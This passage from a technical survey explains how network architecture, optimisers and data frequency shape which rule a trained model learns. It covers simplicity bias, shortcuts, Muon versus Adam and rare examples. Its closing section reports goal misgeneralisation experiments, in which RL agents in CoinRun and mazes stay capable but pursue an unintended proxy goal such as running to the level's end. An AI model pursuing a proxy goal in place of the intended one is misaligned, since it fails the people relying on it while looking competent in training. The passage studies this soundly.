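Each complex function is far less probable than a simple one, but the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows about as $2^K$. If $P(f)$ falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If $P(f)$ falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the total probability at complexity $K$ grows as $2^{0.2K}$, so the functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as probable as those of complexity 20.

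To find out whether this matters for learning, Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias by changing the starting weights of deep tanh networks. Tanh is an activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input, and it squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. When the spread of the starting weights, $\sigma_w$, is small, a deep tanh network is in an ordered regime. As $\sigma_w$ increases, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the simplicity bias weakens. ReLU networks show almost no such change.

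At $\sigma_w = 1$ the total probability was nearly flat across levels of complexity. At $\sigma_w = 8$ the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but this bias was too weak to keep random networks of this kind from nearly always computing complex functions.

The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got every training example right, and tested them on the other 64. There are $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. On simple target functions, the $\sigma_w = 1$ network made far fewer errors than the $\sigma_w = 8$ network. The $\sigma_w = 1$ network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the $\sigma_w = 8$ network usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets, as we'd expect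 if the $\sigma_w = 1$ network's advantage came from its bias matching the target.

Bayes' rule turns the prior into a prediction about trained networks. A function that is wrong on a share $\epsilon(f)$ of all inputs has a chance of about $(1-\epsilon(f))^m$ of being right on all of $m$ randomly chosen training examples. Averaged over training sets, its probability after training should therefore be roughly

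$$P(f \mid S) \propto P(f)\,\bigl(1-\epsilon(f)\bigr)^m.$$

Summing this over $2^{128}$ functions is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues grouped the functions by complexity, took the five with the lowest error at each level, averaged their likelihood terms, and multiplied the result by the prior probability of that level. They compared this prediction with the functions that a variant of stochastic gradient descent found from 1,000 combinations of starting weights and training sets. The main features of the predicted and observed spreads of complexity matched for both values of $\sigma_w$ and for targets of different complexity, even though the prediction used no information about the training algorithm.

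The match concerns only the complexity of the learned function. Two functions of equal complexity can behave very differently, so a developer would want to know more. The system is also tiny. On the standard image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), test errors rose with $\sigma_w$ and with depth, as the theory suggests, but the likelihood was impossible to calculate. Mingard and colleagues present their result as an explanation of why large networks generalise at all. They expect gradient descent to add further biases, and think these probably account for much of the progress in models such as GPT-4.

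### The price of a more complex rule

We can use the same reasoning to estimate how much evidence it takes to overcome a simplicity bias. Suppose an ideal Bayesian learner must choose between an intended rule and a shortcut rule, both of which answer yes or no. The intended rule takes 40 more bits to describe, so before any data the shortcut is $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) times as probable. Suppose also that 1% of the labels in the data are wrong.

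An ambiguous example doesn't move the odds, because both rules give its label the same probability. On a disambiguating example with a correct label, the intended rule gives that label a probability of 0.99 and the shortcut gives it 0.01. The odds shift by a factor of 99, which is $\log_2(99) \approx 6.6$ bits. After $k$ such examples,

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{intended} \mid S)}{P(\text{shortcut} \mid S)} \approx -40 + 6.63\,k.$$

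Six examples leave the shortcut very slightly ahead. With seven, the intended rule is about 85 times as probable as the shortcut. (A disambiguating example with a wrong label would cancel one with a correct label.)

Under Bayes' rule, the seven examples carry the same weight whether they sit among a hundred ambiguous ones or ten million. The intended rule's advantage in average loss was $\varepsilon\Delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of disambiguating examples and $\Delta$ is the extra loss on each, so it shrinks as we add ambiguous examples. Bayes' rule adds up the evidence without dividing by the number of examples $n$, so the total is $n\varepsilon\Delta$, where $n\varepsilon$ is the number of disambiguating examples. The formula for the Boolean networks has the same property, because $(1-\epsilon)^m$ is close to $e^{-\epsilon m}$ when $\epsilon$ is small, and $\epsilon m$ is the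 expected number of training examples that the function gets wrong.

The calculation leaves out a third candidate, the shortcut with a memorised list of exceptions. Identifying one example among 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, twice the 6.6 bits saved by getting its label right. An ideal learner would therefore treat the first few exceptions as labelling errors and then switch to the intended rule. A real network may be able to memorise an exception in fewer bits, and gradient descent on an average loss doesn't compute Bayesian odds, so the figure of seven doesn't predict what a real training run will do.

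*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related theory on trained networks. In this theory, a learner picks the rule that minimises the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to correct its predictions on $N$ training labels. The learner switches to a more complex and more accurate rule once $N$ exceeds the gap in description length divided by the average number of correction bits saved per example. In the example above, if one training example in a thousand is disambiguating, the switch comes at a little over 6,000 examples.

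Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above five. In one version of the task, the colour of the digit also predicted the label, less reliably but more simply. They varied the size of the training dataset. To test which feature a network relied on, they shuffled each feature among the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. Across all their configurations, the dataset size at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the size the theory predicted. The networks switched gradually, though, whereas the theory has them drop one feature entirely and take up the other.

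They measured the description length of a rule by training networks on that rule alone and summing the excess loss until the networks had learned it. A "complex" rule is then one that such networks need many examples to learn, so the result is somewhat less striking than a prediction from an independent measure of complexity would be. The prediction could still have failed, because a network's behaviour with two competing rules needn't follow from its behaviour with each one separately.

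In a second version of the task, the images carried watermarks from a large set of random patterns. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but a network had to memorise many of them to benefit. With a moderate amount of data, the simplicity bias led the networks to rely on the digit, as intended. With more data of the same kind, they switched to the watermarks, which would be useless on images from a new source.

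### Activation functions

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) show in *Neural Redshift* that the simplicity bias seen in the seven-input experiments depends on a network's parts, so not all neural networks share it. They gave many kinds of network random weights, computed the outputs over a regular grid of inputs, and measured complexity by Fourier frequency, by polynomial order and by Lempel–Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

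Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales signals to a standard size, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Layer width made no difference.

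Teney and colleagues also built a network without the bias, in which each weight directly sets the strength or the shift of one Fourier component. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. The network can be trained by gradient descent but is practically useless. This helps explain an earlier finding by other researchers that networks with random weights generalise well if they happen to fit the training data. The finding holds with a different loss function but not with the unbiased architecture. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) similarly explains that random search is feasible because simple target functions have a comparatively large share of the prior, so it takes few draws to find a function that fits.

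The preference in random networks carries over to trained ones. In one test, networks answered a yes-or-no question about the remainder of a sum after division by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the answer alternate faster as the sum grows, which gives it a higher Fourier frequency. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three divisors but generalised only for 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three once the researchers had tuned a multiplier that shifts the bias towards complexity. Others failed whatever the multiplier, so complexity can't be the only factor.

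In a second test, every image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and either was enough to predict the label. Networks with the strongest bias towards simplicity relied on the colour. Reliance on the digit peaked at an intermediate level of complexity. The training data were the same throughout, so the architecture determined which rule the networks learned.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an algorithm could find better activation functions than ReLU for tasks that may call for more complex functions. An inner loop trained a network from fresh random weights with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop changed the activation function to improve accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, the search gained very little. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a curve almost identical to GELU, a smooth variant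 of ReLU that is already widely used. But when the network had to output the class of the same images as a number on a scale, the search found irregular activation functions that were clearly better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

Tabular data gave a similar result. On 16 real datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Teney and colleagues attribute this to how abruptly the right answer can change in tabular data. Moving from one day of the week to the next can alter it completely, whereas two similar photographs nearly always have the same label. The usual simplicity bias therefore seems to suit the image tasks on which researchers developed these architectures, but it may not suit others.

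The same study tested a way to steer networks away from a shortcut. Its training images combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and both predicted the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, and did no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. An activation function designed for the photographs made the networks rely more on them, but accuracy stayed below that of networks trained on photographs with uninformative digits. With enough further training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit. Finding this activation function also required validation images on which only the photograph predicted the label, so the study still used disambiguating examples, but to choose the architecture instead of the weights.

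### Transformers

In a transformer, attention favours complexity because it multiplies signals together, while residual connections and layer normalisation favour simplicity. *Neural Redshift* tests the net effect by generating 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with random weights in place of its trained ones. The sequences were fairly compressible on average. Replacing the GELU activation with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex, much as in simpler networks.

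A strong simplicity bias can also hinder transformers. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes research on Boolean functions in which the bias was so extreme that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which transformers failed to learn.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, applied the search for better components to small transformers. The gains were large on algorithmic tasks. For example, training on four-digit addition converged two to three times faster. But these designs rarely helped on other tasks, and many did worse than the standard transformer. On language, most gains in predicting the next token were below one percentage point, and components designed for one text dataset worked about equally well on another. The researchers also tried to improve softmax, which transformers use both inside attention and at the output, but the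 search barely changed it. They conclude that standard transformers are close to a local optimum for language and badly suited to algorithmic tasks. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that the differences may vanish with more data.

Small differences on the training distribution don't guarantee small differences elsewhere. Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, varied the function that attention uses to weight earlier tokens. With softmax, the weights must sum to one, so more weight on one token means less on the others. A sigmoid sets each weight separately. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on web text, using the sigmoid in 0, 3, 6, 9 or all 12 of the attention heads in each layer. Everything else was the same across versions, including the order of the data, and they trained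 each version with five random seeds.

| Text | All softmax | Half and half | All sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, as in training | 21.26 | 21.37 | 21.79 |
| News | 24.47 | 24.75 | 24.81 |
| Tweets | 133.65 | 140.10 | 152.92 |
| Computer code | 14.40 | 13.77 | 11.67 |
| Biomedical papers | 64.29 | 60.51 | 47.24 |
| Scientific papers | 104.98 | 99.50 | 76.86 |

The numbers are perplexities, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The all-softmax model does slightly better than the all-sigmoid model on web text but much worse on scientific papers. Perplexity exaggerates gaps when the loss is high, but the gap in the loss itself still grows from about 0.025 on web text to 0.31 on scientific papers. A developer who chose between these models by their performance on web text would have picked the one that does much worse on scientific papers.

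Kang and colleagues suggest that softmax suits short, informal texts in which a few words carry most of the information, and that the sigmoid suits long technical documents in which relevant material is spread out. They came to this explanation after seeing the results, and two of their 15 kinds of text don't fit it. On several others, such as news and dialogue, the choice hardly mattered. The experiment measured only prediction, so it gives no direct evidence about whether attention functions affect which of two rules a model follows. It does show that an architectural choice can have an effect that is hard to see on the training data but becomes large out of distribution.

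### Simple in which language?

All of this relies on a measure of simplicity, and every such measure depends on a language for describing functions. The intended rule is as simple as can be in a language that has a one-letter name for it. In the calculation above, a change of language could reverse the order of the two rules before any data arrive. Kolmogorov complexity is usually defended on the grounds that switching between general programming languages changes it by at most a constant, but that constant is the length of a program that translates one language into the other, which can easily exceed 40 bits. The straight lines and tailor-made cubics in the nineteen-number problem raise the same difficulty.

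The experiments partly answer the objection. Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures give similar results to Lempel–Ziv, and in *Neural Redshift* the Lempel–Ziv measure agrees closely with Fourier frequency, a different kind of measure. (The polynomial measure adds little to this because it is a close variant of the Fourier one.) However, in their 2025 study, Teney and colleagues found networks with the same measured complexity but different accuracy on photographs of house numbers, so something else about the activation function was affecting generalisation. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) cites several studies of an implicit simplicity bias in neural networks, as well as evidence against one.

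A network's bias can disfavour functions that are simple to program, such as parity. The parity of seven inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A program can compute it in one line, but it is hard for standard networks to learn. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studies a simplified network with discrete weights and proves that its architectures correspond exactly to expressions in disjunctive normal form, which are lists of "and" conditions joined by "or". A function's prior probability under this network falls exponentially with the length of its shortest such expression. For parity, that expression is as long as it can be, with 64 conditions that each mention all seven inputs, so parity's prior probability is among the lowest.

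It seems best, then, to let the learner define the description language. Marty and colleagues do this when they measure description length by how quickly a network learns, and they note that the result depends on any prior knowledge in the learning algorithm. The 40 bits in the calculation can likewise mean that the network's prior makes the shortcut $2^{40}$ times as probable, whatever a programmer would say about the two rules. The calculation is then consistent, but we can't use it to predict anything until we measure the prior. With a hundred million random draws, we can't detect a function with a probability much below $10^{-8}$, or about 27 bits, so a gap of 40 bits is too large to measure by direct sampling. For a rule like "reply in the language of the question", we would also be sampling from the wrong distribution, because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, and pretraining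 can make a complex rule much easier to learn.

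## What does gradient descent add to that preference?

The prior over functions does not account for training, and the path gradient descent takes from its starting weights can also favour one rule over another. A model with only two weights can show how this happens and how the frequency of the examples affects it.

### Two features, one of them unreliable

Suppose a model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and answers with the sign of that output. Most training inputs are $(2s, s)$ with label $s$, where $s$ is +1 or −1. A small fraction $q$ are $(-2s, s)$, also with label $s$. The second feature always equals the label, while the first is twice as large but has the wrong sign on the rare inputs. The common inputs are ambiguous because either feature alone predicts their labels, and the rare inputs are disambiguating because only the second feature does.

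Write $u = 2w_1 + w_2$ for the output on $(2, 1)$ and $v = -2w_1 + w_2$ for the output on $(-2, 1)$. Both should be 1. (The inputs with $s = -1$ are mirror images and give the same errors.) The squared-error loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)(1-u)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}q(1-v)^2.$$

Gradient flow is gradient descent with extremely small steps, where time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. It changes the weights at the rates

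$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 2(1-q)(1-u) - 2q(1-v), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = (1-q)(1-u) + q(1-v).$$

If both weights start at zero, nearly all the early gradient comes from the common inputs. The first weight grows twice as fast as the second because its feature is twice as large, so the weights stay close to a ratio of 2 to 1 until $u$ reaches 1, at about $(0.4, 0.2)$. The error on the common inputs shrinks roughly as $e^{-5t}$, so this takes about one unit of time. By then the model has learned the shortcut, and it outputs −0.6 on the input $(-2, 1)$, whose label is +1.

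To find out how long the shortcut lasts, we combine the two rates above:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 5(1-q)(1-u) - 3q(1-v), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -3(1-q)(1-u) + 5q(1-v).$$

The common inputs hold $u$ very close to 1, at the point where the two terms of $du/dt$ cancel, which means $(1-q)(1-u) = \tfrac{3}{5}q(1-v)$. Substituting this into the second equation gives $dv/dt = 3.2\,q(1-v)$. Since $v$ starts this phase at −0.6,

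$$1 - v = 1.6\,e^{-3.2qt},$$

and $v$ becomes positive at $t = \ln(1.6)/(3.2q) \approx 0.147/q$. With 1% disambiguating examples this is about 15 units of time, and with 0.1% it is about 147. The weights eventually approach $(0, 1)$, the intended rule, for any $q$ above zero. If $q$ is exactly zero, they stay at $(0.4, 0.2)$ forever.

The size of the unreliable feature determines the model's early output. If that size is $a$ instead of 2, the early output on a disambiguating input with label +1 is $(1-a^2)/(1+a^2)$, which is negative only when $a$ is greater than 1. Rescaling the same feature to half the size of the reliable one would give +0.6, so the model would be right from the start. But making the feature larger hardly prolongs the error. Even for a very large $a$, the output turns positive at about $0.173/q$.

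If each step uses a single example and the learning rate is $\eta$, the model's answer changes after about $0.147/\eta$ disambiguating examples. With $\eta = 0.01$ that is about 15 examples, whether they come among a thousand ambiguous ones or a million. An ideal Bayesian learner's answer also depends on the number of disambiguating examples and not on their share. Gradient descent, however, counts the same example again on every pass through the data, and the number required depends on the learning rate, which isn't evidence. The model has no spare weights for memorising exceptions, so a large network may behave differently.

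### The smallest weights that fit

Every pair of weights on the line $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits the common inputs perfectly. Gradient descent goes to $(0.4, 0.2)$, the point on that line closest to zero. For any linear model trained on squared error from zero weights, it likewise finds the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so the weights are always a combination of training inputs. Any other solution differs from this one by a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, and adding such a vector can only make the weights longer.

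*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes this bias as a way of breaking ties between models that all fit the training data exactly, and calls it implicit because nobody designed the algorithm to have it. In the two-feature model, small weights aren't always a good sign, because a large feature needs only a small weight to affect the output. A minimum-norm bias therefore favours large features whether or not they are reliable.

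When a linear classifier can separate its training data, training with the cross-entropy loss keeps increasing the size of its weights, but their direction converges. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier proofs about that direction. The margin is the smallest lead that the correct answer has over a wrong one on any training example. Gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest margin for weights of a given length. Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, approaches the direction with the largest margin for a given size of the biggest weight. For the common inputs in the two-feature model, these directions are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ respectively. Adam therefore relies somewhat less on the large feature, but still enough to get the disambiguating inputs wrong.

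### Low Fourier frequencies first

Many networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias. This resembles the head start of the larger feature. In a simplified linear model of training, the error is a sum of sine waves, and gradient descent corrects those with low Fourier frequency fastest. Basri and colleagues proved this for evenly spread training inputs, and later found that learning is also faster where examples are denser. An abrupt exception in a sparsely sampled region should be slow to learn for both reasons.

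Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs measured the effect in ordinary image classifiers in *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2022). A Fourier transform over all possible images is infeasible, so they altered the labels in CIFAR-10. They took some probability away from each correct label and spread it evenly over the ten classes, varying the amount as a sine wave of the image's overall magnitude. Then they trained networks on the altered labels and checked when the predictions for new images began to follow the wave. The networks learned waves of low enough frequency almost immediately, but did not learn those of high enough frequency within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a given wave more readily.

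They also blended pairs of images in small steps and recorded how abruptly the output changed along the way. As CIFAR-10 training went on, the output became smoother between images of the same class and more abrupt between images of different classes. This difference was larger in more accurate networks. Generalising well on these images evidently requires some high frequencies between classes.

More recent work raises doubts about how much of this comes from gradient descent. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues point out that studies of spectral bias mix the effects of the optimiser with those of the architecture, since random ReLU networks already favour low frequencies. They also took an architecture that favours simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex one. Training didn't end at a complex function, so the simplicity of the final function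 doesn't depend on starting from a simple one. They conclude that the architecture influences both the initial and final functions, but say their results don't invalidate research on the biases of gradient descent.

### Optimisers that rescale the gradient

After the two-feature model has fitted the common inputs, the remaining gradient is proportional to $q$. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, so the shortcut lasts for a time proportional to $1/q$. An optimiser that scales up small gradients can correct the shortcut sooner.

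Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount at each step, and the gradient determines only the direction. In the two-feature model, both weights rise together to about $(1/3, 1/3)$ at time $1/3$, where the output on $(-2, 1)$ is $-1/3$. The second weight then keeps rising at full speed, while the first alternates between up and down steps and falls at half that speed on average, which keeps $u$ close to 1. The output on $(-2, 1)$ turns positive at time $1/2$, however small $q$ is. This result requires steps that are small compared with $q$ and gradients computed from the whole dataset. If each step uses one example, the disambiguating examples again affect only a share $q$ of the steps.

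Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, rescales the update to a whole weight matrix at once. The singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$ splits a gradient matrix $G$ into a sum of perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal, so its update is approximately $UV^\top$. The literature calls such methods spectral, referring to singular values rather than Fourier frequency. According to *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), this stops "a few high-energy directions from dominating the update". If rare examples have their own directions, Muon's steps along them are as large as its steps along the directions of common examples.

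Vasudeva and colleagues worked this out for a linear classifier with squared error, whose classes have perpendicular average inputs of length $\mu$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Starting from zero, plain gradient descent learns the component for a class of frequency $p$ as

$$w(t) = \frac{\mu p}{\mu^2 p + \sigma^2}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu^2 p + \sigma^2)t}\right).$$

Under gradient descent, each component at first grows at the rate $\mu p$, in proportion to the frequency of its class. Under the idealised version of Muon, every component grows at the same constant rate until it reaches its final value. The final values are the same under both methods.

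One of the paper's examples has three classes with frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%, $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.125$. By the formula, gradient descent gets 90% of the way to their final values at times 3.7, 5.4 and 7.1, respectively. The idealised Muon finishes at times 0.80, 0.71 and 0.62, with the rarest class first because it starts closest to its final value. The two optimisers' times aren't comparable because their steps have different sizes. Adding layers to the linear model speeds up all the components and narrows the gaps between their finishing times.

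### Rare classes and rare facts

An experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues closely resembles the two-feature problem. They trained a small network on coloured handwritten digits, in which each digit had its usual colour 99% of the time. The strongest components of the images corresponded to colour, and weaker ones to the digit's shape. They compared Muon with two other optimisers that use momentum (a running average of past gradients). One rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length, and the other, Signum, uses only the sign of each entry. All three were nearly perfect on digits with the usual colour. On digits with the opposite colour, Muon was more accurate, especially early in training, and the other two took much longer to improve.

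Muon had a similar advantage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the common classes had 20 times as many images as the rare ones. Accuracy on the common classes was about the same for all three optimisers, and Muon's lead on the rare classes was again largest early in training. These comparisons used Signum, which only approximates Adam, instead of Adam itself.

In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, Adam and Muon on a language model with 160 million weights. They trained it to answer questions about the birthdays, employers and other details of more than 200,000 invented people. The number of times each person appeared in the training data followed a power law, so a few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely. They measured whether the first token of each answer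 was correct. All three optimizers came close to perfect accuracy on the most frequent people. On the rare ones, SGD did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon did substantially better than Adam, with less variation between runs.

The same researchers explain the result with a one-layer model that stores $K$ facts in a matrix. Suppose 20% of the facts make up 80% of the training data, so each common fact occurs 16 times as often as each rare one. One large step of gradient descent from zero raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to the fact's frequency. With 10,000 facts, a step large enough to give the common answers a probability of 90% raises their scores by about 11.4. The scores of the rare answers rise by a sixteenth of that, about 0.7, which gives them a probability of 0.02%, compared with 0.01% for a random guess. The frequencies appear as singular values of this gradient.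 Muon makes these equal, so the rare answers also get a probability close to 90%.

Wang and colleagues prove that Muon's result doesn't depend on which perpendicular vectors represent the facts, but sign descent's does. If each fact uses its own coordinates, sign descent learns all facts equally well. If the facts share coordinates, it can learn some much less well than others, because taking the sign of each entry mixes up their directions. Real networks are messier than this setup, but the theory fits a test in which Muon trained only some of the matrices. On ordinary web text, the loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. It was 3.59 when Muon trained only the matrices thought to store facts, and 3.89 when it trained only those that determine which tokens the model attends to.

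Learning rare examples faster isn't always desirable. If the unusual 1% of the training data are labelling errors, an optimiser that gives more weight to their direction will presumably learn the errors sooner. Muon also doesn't help the network learn a rare example that shares its directions with common ones. In the linear theory with squared error, Muon reaches the same final solution by a different path, so most of its advantage disappears if training runs long enough. With cross-entropy, the final solutions can differ because each optimiser maximises the margin under its own norm of the weights.

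### Optimiser or architecture?

Chiang and colleagues argued in 2023 that gradient descent contributes little to generalisation. They used a method called guess and check to find random networks that happened to fit the training data, and these did about as well on new data as trained networks. This led them to the volume hypothesis, that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't. On this view, nearly any optimiser would work, because the architecture already makes good solutions easy to find.

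Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, reran the comparison and traced the similarity to the starting weights. They collected 2,000 networks from each method that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD got 83.6% of new images right and guess and check got 82.8%. Those weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network fitted the data, so SGD almost stopped. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. Nearly all the networks found by guess and check improved when Peleg and Hein trained them further with SGD.

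We can see why the starting weights matter in the two-feature model without disambiguating examples. Suppose guess and check draws both weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and keeps the pairs that fit. These pairs are scattered along the line $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$, centred on $(0.4, 0.2)$, and about 37% of them give the right answer on $(-2, 1)$. Gradient descent from the same random weights gives exactly the same distribution, because it never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the training inputs. From very small weights, it nearly always gives the wrong answer. The prior leans towards the shortcut, and gradient descent from a small start turns this into a near certainty. (In Peleg and Hein's experiment the stronger bias was helpful.)

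Peleg and Hein also found that SGD improved as networks got wider, while guess and check hardly changed, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guess and check worse and made SGD either worse or no better, and they attribute this effect to the architecture. The compute needed for guess and check grows exponentially with the number of training examples, so these experiments used at most a few dozen images and two classes. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful with more data.

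*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results for a simpler problem, in which a product of weight matrices must reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few measurements. The hidden matrix has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all its entries. As the layers get wider, the entries of a random product become independent of one another, so guess and check predicts the rest of the matrix no better than it would without the measurements. As the number of layers grows, a random product gets closer to rank one, so guess and check becomes accurate if the hidden matrix also has rank one. In experiments with 5-by-5 matrices and 15 measurements, gradient descent did well at all widths and depths with the kinds of activation that the theorems cover.

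The theorem about width excludes ReLU networks, and the one about depth covers only networks with no activation function. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, address ReLU networks directly. They imagine choosing weights uniformly at random from all those that fit $n$ training examples in a network of width $W$ and depth $D$. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could explain the data, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most about

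$$\frac{wdWD}{n},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and constants. The reason is that a large network can reproduce a small one in an enormous number of ways. For example, a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every input can have any outgoing weights without affecting the result. These copies of the small network take up much more volume than the settings that fit the training data and fail elsewhere. A version of the result survives some corrupted labels, even though the network must fit those too.

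This doesn't contradict the result about wide matrix products, because if $W$ grows while $n$ stays the same, the bound eventually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Madhow and Wang show that a ReLU network can generalise without help from the optimiser when there are enough data, though their method of choosing weights is far too slow for practical use. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) cites studies in which SGD behaved much like uniform sampling from the networks that fit, as well as cases where its bias didn't help. The match that Mingard and colleagues found on Boolean functions also supports the architectural explanation. The evidence suggests that architecture can explain a large part of why networks generalise, but that the optimiser can contribute substantially when data are scarce and networks are wide.

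A developer can't tell from either side's accuracy figures which rule a network has learned, because the test inputs came from the same source as the training data. A two-feature model that follows the shortcut would be right on a fraction $1 - q$ of such inputs. If $q$ is one in a thousand, it would score 99.9%, and a developer could easily miss the difference between the shortcut and the intended rule in an ordinary test.

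## How common must the cases that separate two rules be?

To find out how many disambiguating examples a network needs, researchers build training sets with a known share of them and test the trained network on inputs for which the two rules give different answers. Many of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the network controls an agent in a simulated world and receives rewards for some outcomes instead of being given correct answers. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. The function that turns the agent's observations into actions is called its policy. Training maximises the average reward over the situations it samples, so common situations count for more than rare ones, as they do in an average loss.

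### Capable agents with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

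An agent that died at the first obstacle would have lost its capabilities, which is different from goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by comparing two explanations of the agent's behaviour $\tau$ in the new levels. The behaviour has probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ under a mixture of arbitrary policies. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is, on average, larger than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

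"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" names two preconditions for an agent to learn the wrong goal. The training levels must be varied enough to teach general skills, and some other goal must coincide with the intended one in training but differ from it later. The paper argues that almost every real problem meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases. One of its maze experiments measured such a bias by rewarding an agent for reaching a yellow line, then letting it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training favoured colour over shape.

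In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for the coin much more often, and higher shares improved this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. Mazes were harder, because when Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within a region around the upper right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

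### Rarer disambiguating levels

The CoinRun experiment tried no share between zero and 2%. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, covered a much wider range, from one level in 100,000 to one in ten. In their main example, a mouse moves through a maze of 13 by 13 squares, about a quarter of them walls, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In most training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner. These levels are ambiguous, because "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" call for the same route. In a fraction $\alpha$ of the levels the cheese is in a random place, and nearly all of these are disambiguating. (A few aren't, for example because walls cut off the cheese.)

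Their first theorem concerns training that ends with a nearly optimal policy. Suppose the return, which is the reward after a small discount for each step taken, always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that training finds some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. (This $\varepsilon$ is an optimisation error, whereas in the earlier calculations it was the share of disambiguating examples, which is now $\alpha$.) A policy that always goes to the corner is optimal on the ambiguous levels and loses at most 1 on each of the others, so

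$$V(\text{corner}) \ge V(\text{best}) - \alpha.$$

If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the corner policy therefore counts as near-optimal. Its failure appears only after training. If a share $\beta$ of the new levels are disambiguating and the policy loses more than $C$ on each, its average return across the new levels is more than $\beta C$ below the best.

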